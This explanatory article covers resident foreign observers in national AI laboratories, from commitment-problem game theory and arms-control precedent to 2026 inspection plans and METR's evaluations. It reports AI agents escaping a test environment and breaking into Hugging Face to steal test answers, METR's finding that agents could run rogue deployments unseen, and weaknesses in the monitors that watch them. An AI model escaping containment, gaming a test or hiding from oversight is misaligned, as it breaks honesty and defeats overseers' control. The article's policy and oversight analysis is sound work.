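# Resident foreign observers inside a leading state's national AI laboratories

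## What resident observers are meant to do

A resident observer answers to a foreign state or an international body and works continuously at a site on another state's territory, unlike an ordinary inspector, who visits and leaves. The best-known examples come from arms control in the late 1980s, when American and Soviet inspectors began living beside each other's missile plants. A state far ahead in artificial intelligence (AI) could similarly let its rivals' nationals, or the staff of an international agency, work inside the laboratories that build its most capable systems. The rivals could then see what systems are coming and learn early if the leader breaks a promise. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose a version with American and Chinese inspectors, which they call whole-lab inspection.

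A frontier AI laboratory is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models of its time. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists three inputs to a model: data (the text and other media it learns from), algorithms (the code that turns data into a working model) and compute (the specialised chips that do the calculating). Training is the long calculation that creates the model. It produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A laboratory also holds algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for building better models. Some of these are short enough for a person to memorise and take elsewhere.

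### The commitment problem

The argument for admitting foreign observers starts from the question of why states fight at all. War is destructive, so two sensible governments should always be able to find a division of what they are disputing that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail to settle on one. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because both sides know that one of them will later be strong enough to break its promise. This can happen even if neither side is greedy or misinformed. On Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it never expects an invasion.

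A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a leader and a follower dispute something worth 100 a year. Both discount the future by a factor of 0.9, so 100 next year counts as 90 today, and the endless stream is worth 1,000. The follower can start a conflict that would settle ownership for good, but it would lose 10 by fighting. Its chance of winning is 50% now and will be 10% from next year on.

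Fighting today brings the follower 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490.

Now suppose the follower waits. Next year a fight would bring it only 0.1 × 1,000 − 10 = 90, and the leader can work this out too, so it will never offer more than that. The most the leader can add is the entire prize for the current year, so waiting brings the follower at most 100 + 0.9 × 90 = 181, and it attacks. If the leader would also lose 10 in a conflict, a promise to split the prize evenly for ever would be worth 500 to each side, and both would prefer it to a fight. But next year the leader will gain by cutting the follower back to 90, and no court can enforce the promise.

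In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found a general condition behind cases like this. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side gets what it could win by fighting. In the example, each side could win 490 by fighting today, which leaves a surplus of 20. The leader's fighting value rises to 890 next year, or 801 in today's terms, a shift of 311. Powell lets the rising state be as generous as it credibly can, keeping only what it could win by force, but this raises the follower's 181 only to 199.

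The result depends heavily on how much damage conflict would do to the follower. If the damage exceeded 400, or 40% of everything at stake, the follower would do better to take this year's 100 and accept nothing afterwards. A war between nuclear powers could easily do that much damage, but sabotage of a data centre probably would not. Fearon thinks fear of Russia's growth made Germany more willing to take risks in 1914, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies his argument to a state on the way to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and finds a significant risk of a pre-emptive war.

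### What a warning is worth

If the leader begins the project it had promised to leave alone and an observer in its laboratory reports this, the follower can fight next year, before the shift in power is complete. If the follower's chance of winning at that point is q, waiting is worth 100 + 0.9 × (1,000q − 10), compared with 490 for fighting today.

| Follower's chance when it acts | Value of waiting |
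|---|---|
| 10% (no useful warning) | 181 |
| 30% | 361 |
| 44.3% | 490 |
| 50% | 541 |

So waiting is better only if the follower's chance, which starts at 50%, is still at least about 44% when the warning comes. This assumes the leader hands over the whole prize in the first year. If the leader hands over half, the threshold rises to 49.9%, which leaves almost no room for delay. If the follower's chance fell steadily from 50% to 10% over twelve months, it would pass 44% after about seven weeks, though this is a rough figure because the model counts only whole years.

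Early warning matters more than certain warning. If an observer catches every breach, but only after the follower's odds have fallen to 30%, the follower still attacks today, because its expected payoff is 361 from waiting and 490 from attacking. Suppose instead that the observer misses some breaches, each of which leaves the follower with a payoff of 90, but catches the rest while the odds are still 50%. Waiting is then the better choice as long as the observer catches at least about 86% of breaches, which would be difficult for one person in a building full of engineers.

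The model is highly simplified. In it, each state acts as a single decision-maker, knows the odds and is indifferent to risk. Power shifts once and does not change again. Every warning is true, whereas a real observer could raise a false alarm and start a conflict.

Its largest simplification is to take the follower's decline as given. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, distinguish shifts in power caused by economic growth from those caused by military investment, which a government chooses. They show that when rivals can see that choice perfectly, peace prevails because the threat of preventive war deters the investment. This depends on a delay between the investment and the shift in power. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the nuclear case, in which a weapons programme can take many years, so a stronger state that knows of it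 from the beginning has time to strike before the weapons exist.

This limits what any observer can do. If the leader's future advantage depends on a step it could leave out, such as a training run above an agreed size, then watching for that step may keep the peace. If the advantage comes from ordinary work that the agreement permits, observers can show the follower in detail how its position is declining, but they have no breach to report.

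A leading state has its own reason to want observers in its laboratories. Debs and Monteiro find that when an investment might stay hidden, adversaries may strike without conclusive evidence that it exists. A leading state could therefore be attacked over a project it is not running. Harack and colleagues cite a 1960 remark by the strategist Thomas Schelling that a nation close to having an overwhelming surprise-attack weapon may have reason to renounce it, if it can find a way, to prevent a desperate first strike by its enemy.

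### Informing, warning and binding

An observer might do three different jobs. The first is to inform the outside world by showing that the host keeps its promises. The second is to warn it, either by reporting a breach or by being expelled, since outsiders can also learn from an expulsion. The third is to bind the host by making a breach damaging to it.

Informing changes only what the follower believes the leader is doing. The follower's odds remain 50% now and 10% later. Still, observers can convey information that a press statement cannot. Fearon shows that when an announcement has no downside for a state, the state will make whichever one serves it best, so the listener learns nothing. Letting in foreigners who might catch a violation is much riskier for a host that plans one than for a host that does not, so a host's willingness to admit them is informative.

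Warning also changes only what the follower believes. It gives the follower no chips, weights or weapons, only time to use what it already has. In the example, that means acting at odds of 44% or better instead of 10%. The extra time helps only if the government is willing to use it. Fearon points out that the declining side has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no need to attack today.

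Expulsion is a more ambiguous warning. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares a host that cheats secretly while inspectors are present with one that expels them before arming. The host that expels inspectors gives up surprise, since the other side can respond at once, but it is no longer exposed when the response comes. A host that fears attack may therefore expel inspectors to protect itself, and from outside it looks much like a host preparing to cheat.

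Binding is the hard task, because an observer cannot do it alone. It also requires either a larger response that harm to the observer would set off (a tripwire) or something valuable that the host has placed in the other side's power (a hostage, in bargaining theory). These raise the penalty for a breach but leave the leader's capabilities unchanged. To change those, the leader has to give up some of what makes it strong. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to do this, since it may avoid being attacked by transferring or limiting the sources of its new strength. He interprets the old European practice of territorial "compensation" this way. In the worked example, a transfer that left the follower with a 45% chance next year would make waiting worth 496, enough to keep the peace without an observer. For AI, the transfer might consist of chips or model weights.

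Harack and colleagues write that the purposes of verification are to detect violations, deter them, and let honest parties demonstrate their honesty. They accept that states will also need enforcement. Without it, resident observers can still inform and warn, but binding the leading state requires enforcement from outside the laboratory.

### Transparency against security

If being able to see a state's choices keeps its rivals at peace with it, the state could in principle secure peace by letting foreign observers in. Coe and Vaynman offer the best explanation of why states rarely do this. Access that proves compliance also reveals secrets the other side could exploit. For example, inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it.

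In the model, one state might arm and another watches it. Giving the watcher more access raises the chance that it detects cheating, but may also improve its prospects in a conflict. A workable deal therefore needs enough access to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the watcher would rather exploit what it has learned than honour the agreement. When no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides arm or fight.

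The obstacle to a deal is that openness also gives away useful information. If it didn't, a deal would always exist, however great the temptation to cheat and however slow the other side's response, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. This is because, with complete visibility, a state that cheats under a deal leaves its rival no worse off than if there had been no deal, and a deal that holds saves both states the expense of arming.

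Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods, including the interwar years. France wanted intrusive inspection because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained militarily inferior. Britain resisted because it feared that inspectors would discover British weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the time covered only the building of large warships, which each navy could count through espionage, without inspectors.

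Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets to be mild where the restricted item is large, slow to make and easy to tell apart from civilian goods, and where the site holds few other secrets. Civilian ownership and a free press also help. A private AI company in an open society does well on those last two counts but poorly on most of the others, because a forbidden training run uses the same chips and staff as a permitted one, and the algorithmic secrets are in the same rooms. Harack and colleagues add that the trade-off disappears when a method of checking reveals only compliance. Automated checks might achieve this, but resident observers would also see things unrelated to compliance.

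The trade-off is also different for AI. A leaked floor plan helps a rival attack a missile base but does not give the rival missiles, whereas a leaked training method may give the rival a better model. By Fearon's reasoning, that is a transfer of power, which reduces the follower's decline and with it the motive to attack. The leak that most alarms the leader could therefore also calm the follower, though the leader would probably find little comfort in that.

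A second difficulty, which would remain even if nothing leaked, is proving that something is absent. A state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving it doesn't have one means ruling out every place the capability could be. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can give a highly credible account of what one team is doing and still struggle to show that no other team is doing something forbidden. A resident observer is assigned to a declared site, one that the host has listed as open to inspection, and can vouch for little beyond it.

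Inspectors can partly remedy this by checking declarations for gaps and inconsistencies and by tracking inputs that are in limited supply. If observers could trace 95% of a country's AI chips to permitted work, a hidden project could use only the other 5%, plus any chips the country had made in secret. Whether 5% is small enough to be safe depends on how fast algorithms improve, and Harack and colleagues assume they may improve rapidly.

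### Who has done the inspecting

The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes an Uppsala University database of arms-control agreements since 1817. Several teams studied the database in a two-day research sprint in April 2026. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, sorts 99 verification mechanisms from agreements of 1959 to 2015 by who carries them out. In agreements between two states, 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%) were party-on-party, meaning that each side's own nationals inspected the other. In agreements among many states, 53% were party-on-party, and international bodies carried out the rest.

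*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reports the same 99 mechanisms across 33 treaties, while Chennery and colleagues report them across 31 agreements. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) also uses 31, so that is the safer number. The percentages do not depend on the number of agreements.

Two rivals that reach an agreement on AI would thus have ample precedent for sending their own people. But while institutional bodies ran only 21% of all the mechanisms, they conducted 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which follow when one party questions another's compliance. This is a small sample, and it counts mechanisms written into agreements, which states may seldom have used. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that institutions might be better suited to these cases because a neutral secretariat's findings are harder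 to dismiss as politically motivated. They also warn that formal challenges go unused when a great power backs the suspected state. The leading power itself would presumably be even harder to challenge.

Wan and colleagues scored each agreement's verification from 0 to 100, giving most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. START I and New START, two treaties between Washington and Moscow on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 58.7 and 56.8. The 1987 treaty that put inspectors beside missile plants scored 53.7, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, scored 18.8. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to symmetry, since both superpowers had equal reason and ability to demand rigorous checks of each other. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran fits that explanation badly, because it scored 48.8 even though the parties were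 far from equal. But that deal had stronger states inspecting a weaker one, and a leading AI power that admitted a follower's observers would be accepting the reverse.

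## Two plans from 2026 to put American and Chinese inspectors in AI laboratories

In the summer of 2026, two groups published plans for the leading AI power to admit observers from a country behind it. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the forecast *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040: Plan A* on July 9, according to Timewell (2026). Choussat and Khoja argued for whole-lab inspection on August 5. In both plans, the United States and China slow AI development together, and each sends inspectors to check on the other. Choussat and Khoja would show a company's secrets to one rival government, while the AI Futures Project would rather publish most of them.

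### The July letter and the September summit

In a letter published on July 28, "Pacing the Frontier", 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies warned that AI systems might soon do AI research themselves, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing this research. They did not call for an immediate slowdown or mention foreign inspectors. The full text is in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

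Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, links the letter to a security breach that OpenAI had just disclosed. Two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan cites experts who say that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the laboratories want a neutral party to verify that their rivals have slowed down too.

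OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. By one count that evening, the signatories made up only 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked with the White House about building such tools, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The companies' support matters because they would host the inspectors, but endorsing unspecified tools commits them to very little, and neither endorsement mentions inspectors from China.

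The letter made Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, more hopeful that the world would choose wisely, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, though he stressed that his probabilities were guesses. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a complete halt, asked how the "oversight" in the letter would solve the problem. His question also applies to inspectors, since watching engineers build a dangerous system does not make it safe.

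The two governments have not gone as far as the companies' staff. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, at a summit that *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) describes as short on breakthroughs. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese descriptions of the dialogue, neither of which mentions verification or inspectors. Inspectors are useful mainly for finding what a government would choose not to report to its rival through an incident channel. The next exchange was due by November 2026, but it is unclear whether it took place.

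### Whole-lab inspection

Choussat and Khoja would send human inspectors rather than wait for monitoring devices that reveal only whether a state is complying. They accept that the inspectors will see a great deal. They were answering the many people who favour a slowdown but think it must wait for such devices. Engineers have not yet made the devices robust, and a determined state might fool them by extracting secret keys from a chip or changing its stored data with a laser.

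The inspectors would work on site beside laboratory and data-centre staff, where they could question employees and examine hardware by hand. They could also read, but not change, internal messages, worklogs, code and records of what the chips are doing. Choussat and Khoja compare this to what a company's chief information security officer can see, without the power to operate anything. They think this access would be easy to arrange, because most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log the jobs that run on their chips.

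Inspectors could not read all of that, so they would have AI systems search it for possible violations. Choussat and Khoja suggest using either outside systems that the inspectors trust or the company's own agents. The second option looks weak because a host that planned to cheat would control both the agent and the software that writes the logs. Inspectors would have to compare the logs with something harder to falsify, such as the chips' electricity use.

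The most important rule the inspectors would enforce is a limit on AI systems that design better AI systems. They would look at the jobs using the most computing power and judge whether each was research into more capable AI. They could cap how long AI agents work without supervision, monitor how much computing power a company uses to run its own models internally, and stop AI systems from launching training runs or approving releases.

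Inspectors could also limit post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful product. They would measure how much more capable the model had become and block its release if the gain was too large. They would also read the training data to see which skills it was meant to improve. Safety training and narrow scientific work, such as medicine, could continue. Simpler checks include confirming that a data centre can run models but not train them, or that its kill switches work.

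Most of these rules call for judgement. Choussat and Khoja are encouraged by the Russian and American inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases, but a warhead is easier to recognise than a forbidden experiment. Two honest inspectors could read the same code and disagree about whether it was meant to improve safety or capability. This difficulty is a reason to give inspectors such wide access, but it also means that some of their warnings would be open to dispute.

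If either country refused access or later withdrew it, Choussat and Khoja would have the other resort to coercion. It could restrict exports to its rival's chip industry, sabotage important suppliers, or attack training runs by corrupting the data or damaging the chips with malicious software. The United States, which already restricts chip exports, could probably do more of this than China. But if the host had expelled the inspectors because it feared an attack, as in Coe and Vaynman's model, an automatic campaign of sabotage would confirm that fear.

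### The four AI 2040 proposals

The AI Futures Project sets three conditions for a deal. Each government must be able to verify how the other uses its computing power. Model weights must be safe from theft by states, because a leak would help hidden projects and make misuse easier. Consumers must keep access to the best models. The project compares four arrangements, which differ mainly in how much information leaves the laboratory.

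It prefers *total research transparency*, under which some data centres would only run approved models for customers, while all training and experiments would take place in separate research centres. Companies would continue to own and operate both. Each research centre would keep its model weights, some training data and some settings in a database that no human could read. Everything else, including code and the written reasoning of AI systems, would go into a second database, and any member of the public could help review it by requesting material. Outsiders could also buy computing time and run their own experiments. Resident US and Chinese auditors, with the help of monitoring devices, would make sure that each company's machines recorded their work in these databases.

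To protect the weights, the project would limit the information leaving a research centre to about one megabyte a second. Weights are so large that smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 12 days at that rate, even using the entire channel, and the project would publish a copy of the traffic for everyone to see. A page of text describing a new training method would take less than a hundredth of a second to send. The proposal does not need the limit to protect algorithmic secrets, and it would do almost nothing to protect them.

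The project wants this much openness mainly because it fears badly designed regulation more than hidden projects, a concern that has little to do with rivalry between states. It doubts that a few officials, advised by the companies they regulate, would make good decisions. It also argues that a company has less reason to race for a better algorithm if its competitors will see the result at once. A cheat would find it harder to predict what thousands of outsiders might notice than to outwit a few overworked auditors. However, the project expects leading companies and much of the US executive branch to dislike the idea, and worries that companies might avoid safety research whose results would embarrass them.

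*Filtered transparency* would put the researchers and their computers inside a security boundary, together with US and Chinese auditors who could see enough to verify the deal. Any information could come in, but the only things allowed out would be model weights sent to the centres that serve customers, reports approved by both sides, and the researchers when they went home.

*Algorithmic security* would close the last two of those routes. Researchers and auditors would have to stay on site and could not communicate with anyone outside, and only the weights would leave.

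The fourth option is a *shutdown* of AI research that needs large amounts of computing power. Governments would declare their chips, and inspectors would check them physically, without digital access to the machines. In the AI 2040 scenario, the world does this for about six months in 2029.

| Proposal | Role of US and Chinese auditors | What may leave the site | Estimated leak of algorithmic progress |
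|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Make sure the public record is complete | Nearly everything except weights and some data | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Inspect from inside and write reports | Weights, approved reports, people | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Inspect from inside, with no outside contact | Weights | 14% |
| Shutdown | Check chips physically | No new algorithms to protect | No estimate |

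The AI Futures Project calls these percentages very rough, notes that its members are not security experts, and invites security experts to make their own forecasts, including of how quickly the secrets would escape. The estimates depend on where progress comes from. An improvement in a model's design is easy to describe and would spread quickly, but one from a huge new dataset would be harder to pass on. This would explain why the project estimates that a third of progress does not spread even when companies publish nearly all their research.

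*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical trend in which the computing power needed for a given level of AI falls by two-thirds each year. If a year of progress at that rate leaked to a hidden project in the proportions above, then by a rough calculation the project could do about 2.1 times as much with its chips under total transparency, 1.7 times as much under filtered transparency and 1.2 times as much under algorithmic security. These figures are probably too high for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, whose main protection against leaks is to slow research on algorithms so that there are fewer new secrets.

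### Auditors who can report and auditors who cannot

The largest fall in the estimates, from 47% to 14%, comes with the rule that stops people from leaving or communicating. The rule also applies to the auditors, so it prevents them from passing training methods to a government but also from warning it. The AI Futures Project accepts this consequence. It writes that under algorithmic security, governments would be trusting the auditors inside, because too little information would come out for anyone else to supervise the work.

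Such auditors could still be useful if they had the authority to stop a training run themselves. They would then be closer to guards than observers, and a host that decided to break the agreement could overpower them. Their own government might not find out for some time.

Filtered transparency has a serious weakness because both sides must approve the reports, so a report of cheating would need the consent of the accused. Refusing to approve it would look suspicious, but the host could instead spend weeks arguing about the wording. In the previous section's worked example, a follower whose position declined steadily over a year had only about seven weeks in which a warning was still useful. The AI Futures Project adds that even an approved report could carry stolen weights in a hidden code.

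Auditors might instead send one agreed word each day to show that all was well. A single word could not reveal a training method, and a missing word would raise an alarm. But a government would want to know why the word was missing before risking a conflict over it, and the auditors could not explain without describing the laboratory's work. They could explain fully if they were released after a long quarantine, but that would probably be too late for their government to act.

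Whole-lab inspection avoids this problem by letting inspectors see nearly everything and accepting the leaks. Total research transparency avoids it by having companies publish their algorithmic secrets, which leaves auditors few to steal. Neither plan gives a state both a quick warning and lasting secrecy.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The problem is smaller if nobody is discovering anything new. Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a little below what developers used for leading models in 2025. Smaller runs would need permission if they used more than 10²² operations. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training methods.

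The draft gives inspectors more direct power than either of the 2026 plans. Before a medium-sized run could begin, American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility would each have to approve it in writing, and either could refuse. The company would submit all its training code and give inspectors supervised access to its data, but they could not take data or storage devices away. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. In principle, inspectors would therefore see little that was new, despite having access to a great deal of code. The leader would still lose something at the start, because a company would have to reveal its existing unpublished methods or stop using them.

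Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The country would accept continuous checks there, including by resident inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use. If these checks could not show that the chips were doing permitted work, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors could stay to confirm that they remained off. Scher and colleagues compare this with the American inspectors who monitored a Soviet missile plant and could scan departing vehicles but not enter the plant. They think checks from the perimeter would be too weak for data centres.

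Banned research is harder to find than a banned training run, because a few people might do it on ordinary computers. The draft agreement would therefore allow the United States and China to place auditors in high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories, and to interview researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. The agreement would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

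If one country suspected another of hiding a site, it could request a challenge inspection. If the treaty's Executive Council agreed unanimously, the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. The council's original members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The two countries would therefore have to rely mostly on the resident inspectors and their own intelligence services to check on each other.

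### Hidden and classified sites

A cheating government would not put its forbidden project in a laboratory full of foreign inspectors, so Choussat and Khoja propose looking for hidden projects by counting chips. Because a few companies dominate the supply of AI chips, governments could require them to hand over detailed records of production and sales. Inspectors would compare the total in those records with the number of chips in known laboratories, then use satellite images and electricity data to search for any that were missing.

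The AI Futures Project reaches a similar conclusion. In their summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a hidden project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. At one point its median estimate was equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance of discovery.

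A hidden project with 1.5 million H100s would ruin the halt that MIRI proposes, but the slowdown in Plan A could tolerate it. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach their limit of 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 1.5 million would reach it in about 11 minutes. A real run would be slower, because so many chips are difficult to coordinate, but the project could still break the MIRI limit many times a week. Under Plan A, the open laboratories would keep advancing with far more chips, so the hidden project would probably fall behind.

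Chip counting works less well for classified sites, because it can establish that a military data centre exists but not what happens inside. Choussat and Khoja write about companies and do not explain how inspectors would treat a laboratory that a government had moved onto a military base. The MIRI draft does address sensitive facilities, by allowing lighter physical inspection and more automated checks there. Intelligence agencies would probably never accept the agreement without some such concession, but a government that wanted to hide a project would then know to put it in a sensitive facility. Harack and colleagues likewise expect severe political resistance to detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in fields such as weapons.

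### Do secrets leak anyway?

Choussat and Khoja argue that a leading country would lose little by admitting inspectors, because rivals can already steal its secrets. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat. A foreign state can bribe or threaten them, break into networks, or hide spyware in equipment before it reaches the laboratory. They conclude that if a country tried to race ahead, it would soon lose so many secrets that its rival's algorithms would match its own.

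They do not measure this, and the available evidence is ambiguous. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the American leaders. In 2026, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, put the American lead at perhaps eight months. A gap of that size could mean that secrets leak slowly, or that Chinese companies obtain every secret immediately but lag because of differences in chips, data and other resources.

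The AI Futures Project's estimates partly support Choussat and Khoja. Under filtered transparency, it expects most leaks to come through researchers who go home at night, which they would do with or without foreign auditors. The auditors therefore account only for any additional leaks. The project also considers algorithmic secrets extremely hard to protect against the most capable states, but its estimate for a sealed site is 14%, so it doesn't regard protection as hopeless.

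Inspectors could still add a lot to what a rival learns through theft. A bribed engineer knows one part of a laboratory and takes a risk with every theft, while an inspector with access to the whole laboratory could legally search all of its code every day with the help of an AI system. A method is also worth much less to a rival if it arrives after eight months rather than overnight. Choussat and Khoja's argument therefore shows at most that secrecy is temporary, but temporary secrets may be all that a leader has.

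Physical access also creates a risk to the model weights. The AI Futures Project makes securing the weights a condition of any deal, while Choussat and Khoja describe no special protection for them. Both plans would also face objections under American rules on foreign staff, even if the companies agreed.

### Giving up the lead

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their agreement. They accept it because they think that racing towards superintelligence could kill everyone, whoever wins. The AI Futures Project sees a narrower lead as partly a benefit, because it does not want one company or country to control the strongest AI. An American president who rejected both beliefs would find little in these arguments to justify giving up some or all of the American lead.

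China might not want the deal either. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China is ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies, and may not believe that an eight-month gap in AI will be decisive. One of the plan's authors replied that the side falling behind will generally have more reason to want a deal than the leader does, but conceded that if China caught up, its interest would weaken while America's might grow. This fits the theory of the commitment problem. It also means that the leader is hardest to persuade when its rival most wants a deal.

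Even a willing president could not simply order the laboratories to open. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts decide property disputes. The July letter weakens this objection slightly, since some of the owners now want the government to act. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take control of chips under its constitutional power to seize private property for public use, if it paid compensation.

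### Reasons to stay in the deal

Seeing a rival keep its promise doesn't give a state a reason to keep its own. Plan A tries to give both countries a reason by making them vulnerable to each other. Each would place its newest computers where the other could reach them, and each could destroy the other's computing power if it accepted the same loss in return.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* replies that this is only half an agreement. Plan A describes in detail how each government would monitor the other and how it could retaliate, but it has no procedure for deciding which research to forbid. In one episode of the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators consider it safe, American regulators do not, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban. The critic doubts that either country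 would put its economy at a rival's mercy on those terms.

The critic also contrasts AI with nuclear deterrence, in which radar can show that missiles are in the air and each side knows that the other has radar. The equivalent signal for AI might be a panel of experts who often disagree. A government might also destroy the computers for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for example if it believed that its own economy depended on them less.

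The plan's author replied that even an agreement with so little structure would be better than the present situation, and invited the critic to propose a better one. The reply is reasonable if the alternative is an uncontrolled race, but it does not solve the problem for resident observers, whose reports would often start disputes that Plan A has no procedure to settle.

The MIRI draft is stronger on this point. If the American and Chinese inspectors disagree about a medium-sized run, the run does not go ahead. A country that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If sanctions and other measures fail, the draft permits sabotage or military attack against a project aimed at superintelligence, and asks all parties not to retaliate. A state whose data centre had just been attacked would probably decide how to respond without regard to that request.

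### If only the leader opens its laboratories

Both 2026 plans are reciprocal, and much of their appeal depends on that. Choussat and Khoja expect China to accept inspectors because the United States would accept them too. If only the leading state opened its laboratories, it would learn nothing about its rival's. It could also expel the foreign inspectors without losing any of its own abroad, a risk that helps deter expulsion under a mutual arrangement.

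Leaks would pass information only from the leader to the follower. By Fearon's reasoning they might calm the follower, but to the leader this would look like giving up its advantage for peace without getting a promise in return. The follower could use what it learned to race harder. Similarly, Scher and colleagues think a one-sided pause would delay AI by only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

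One-sided access could still help a leader whose rivals wrongly suspected it of a dangerous project, because observers could show that the declared laboratory was not carrying it out. But the observers would need a specific promise to check. Otherwise, they could report only that their own country was falling further behind. A leader acting alone would do better to promise something narrow, such as a limit on the size of its training runs, and to show observers its chips and computing records instead of its code. The observers could then warn of an oversized run at that site without learning how to copy it, though they would miss a breakthrough made within the limit.

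## Outsiders already inside AI companies, and what a resident observer could learn

No foreign government is publicly known to have an observer inside an American AI company. During 2026, however, several companies let private evaluators test unreleased models, read internal records and, in a few cases, work on the premises. These evaluators worked at the companies' invitation and answered to no state, but they did some of what a resident observer would do and published accounts of what they could and could not see.

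### METR's work inside the companies

The best-documented outsider is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models. In May 2026 it published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the risk of AI systems causing harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). They let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it unpublished information, including how their staff used AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation.

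Some of the evidence came from METR's own tests and some from the companies' answers to its questions. For example, the companies said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR could not easily determine an engineer's intentions by testing the models. METR then wrote each company a private report, and the company decided which of the unpublished evidence METR could disclose, as backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* explains. The companies had no other editorial control.

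For the same report, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors its agents for serious misbehaviour. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The testers found weaknesses at both companies. But they examined only one kind of system, while a resident observer would have to work out what a whole company was doing.

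METR had a broader task in the summer, when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. The two sides agreed on seven questions and excluded others, such as whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also could not use the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers as well. The Decoder reported that METR had earlier argued that a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved and might take weeks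 or months.

On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, and the investigators substantially revised their report. So an observer who relies on the host to choose the records can get an incomplete picture even if the host is helpful, and would have little chance of getting a complete one if the host were dishonest.

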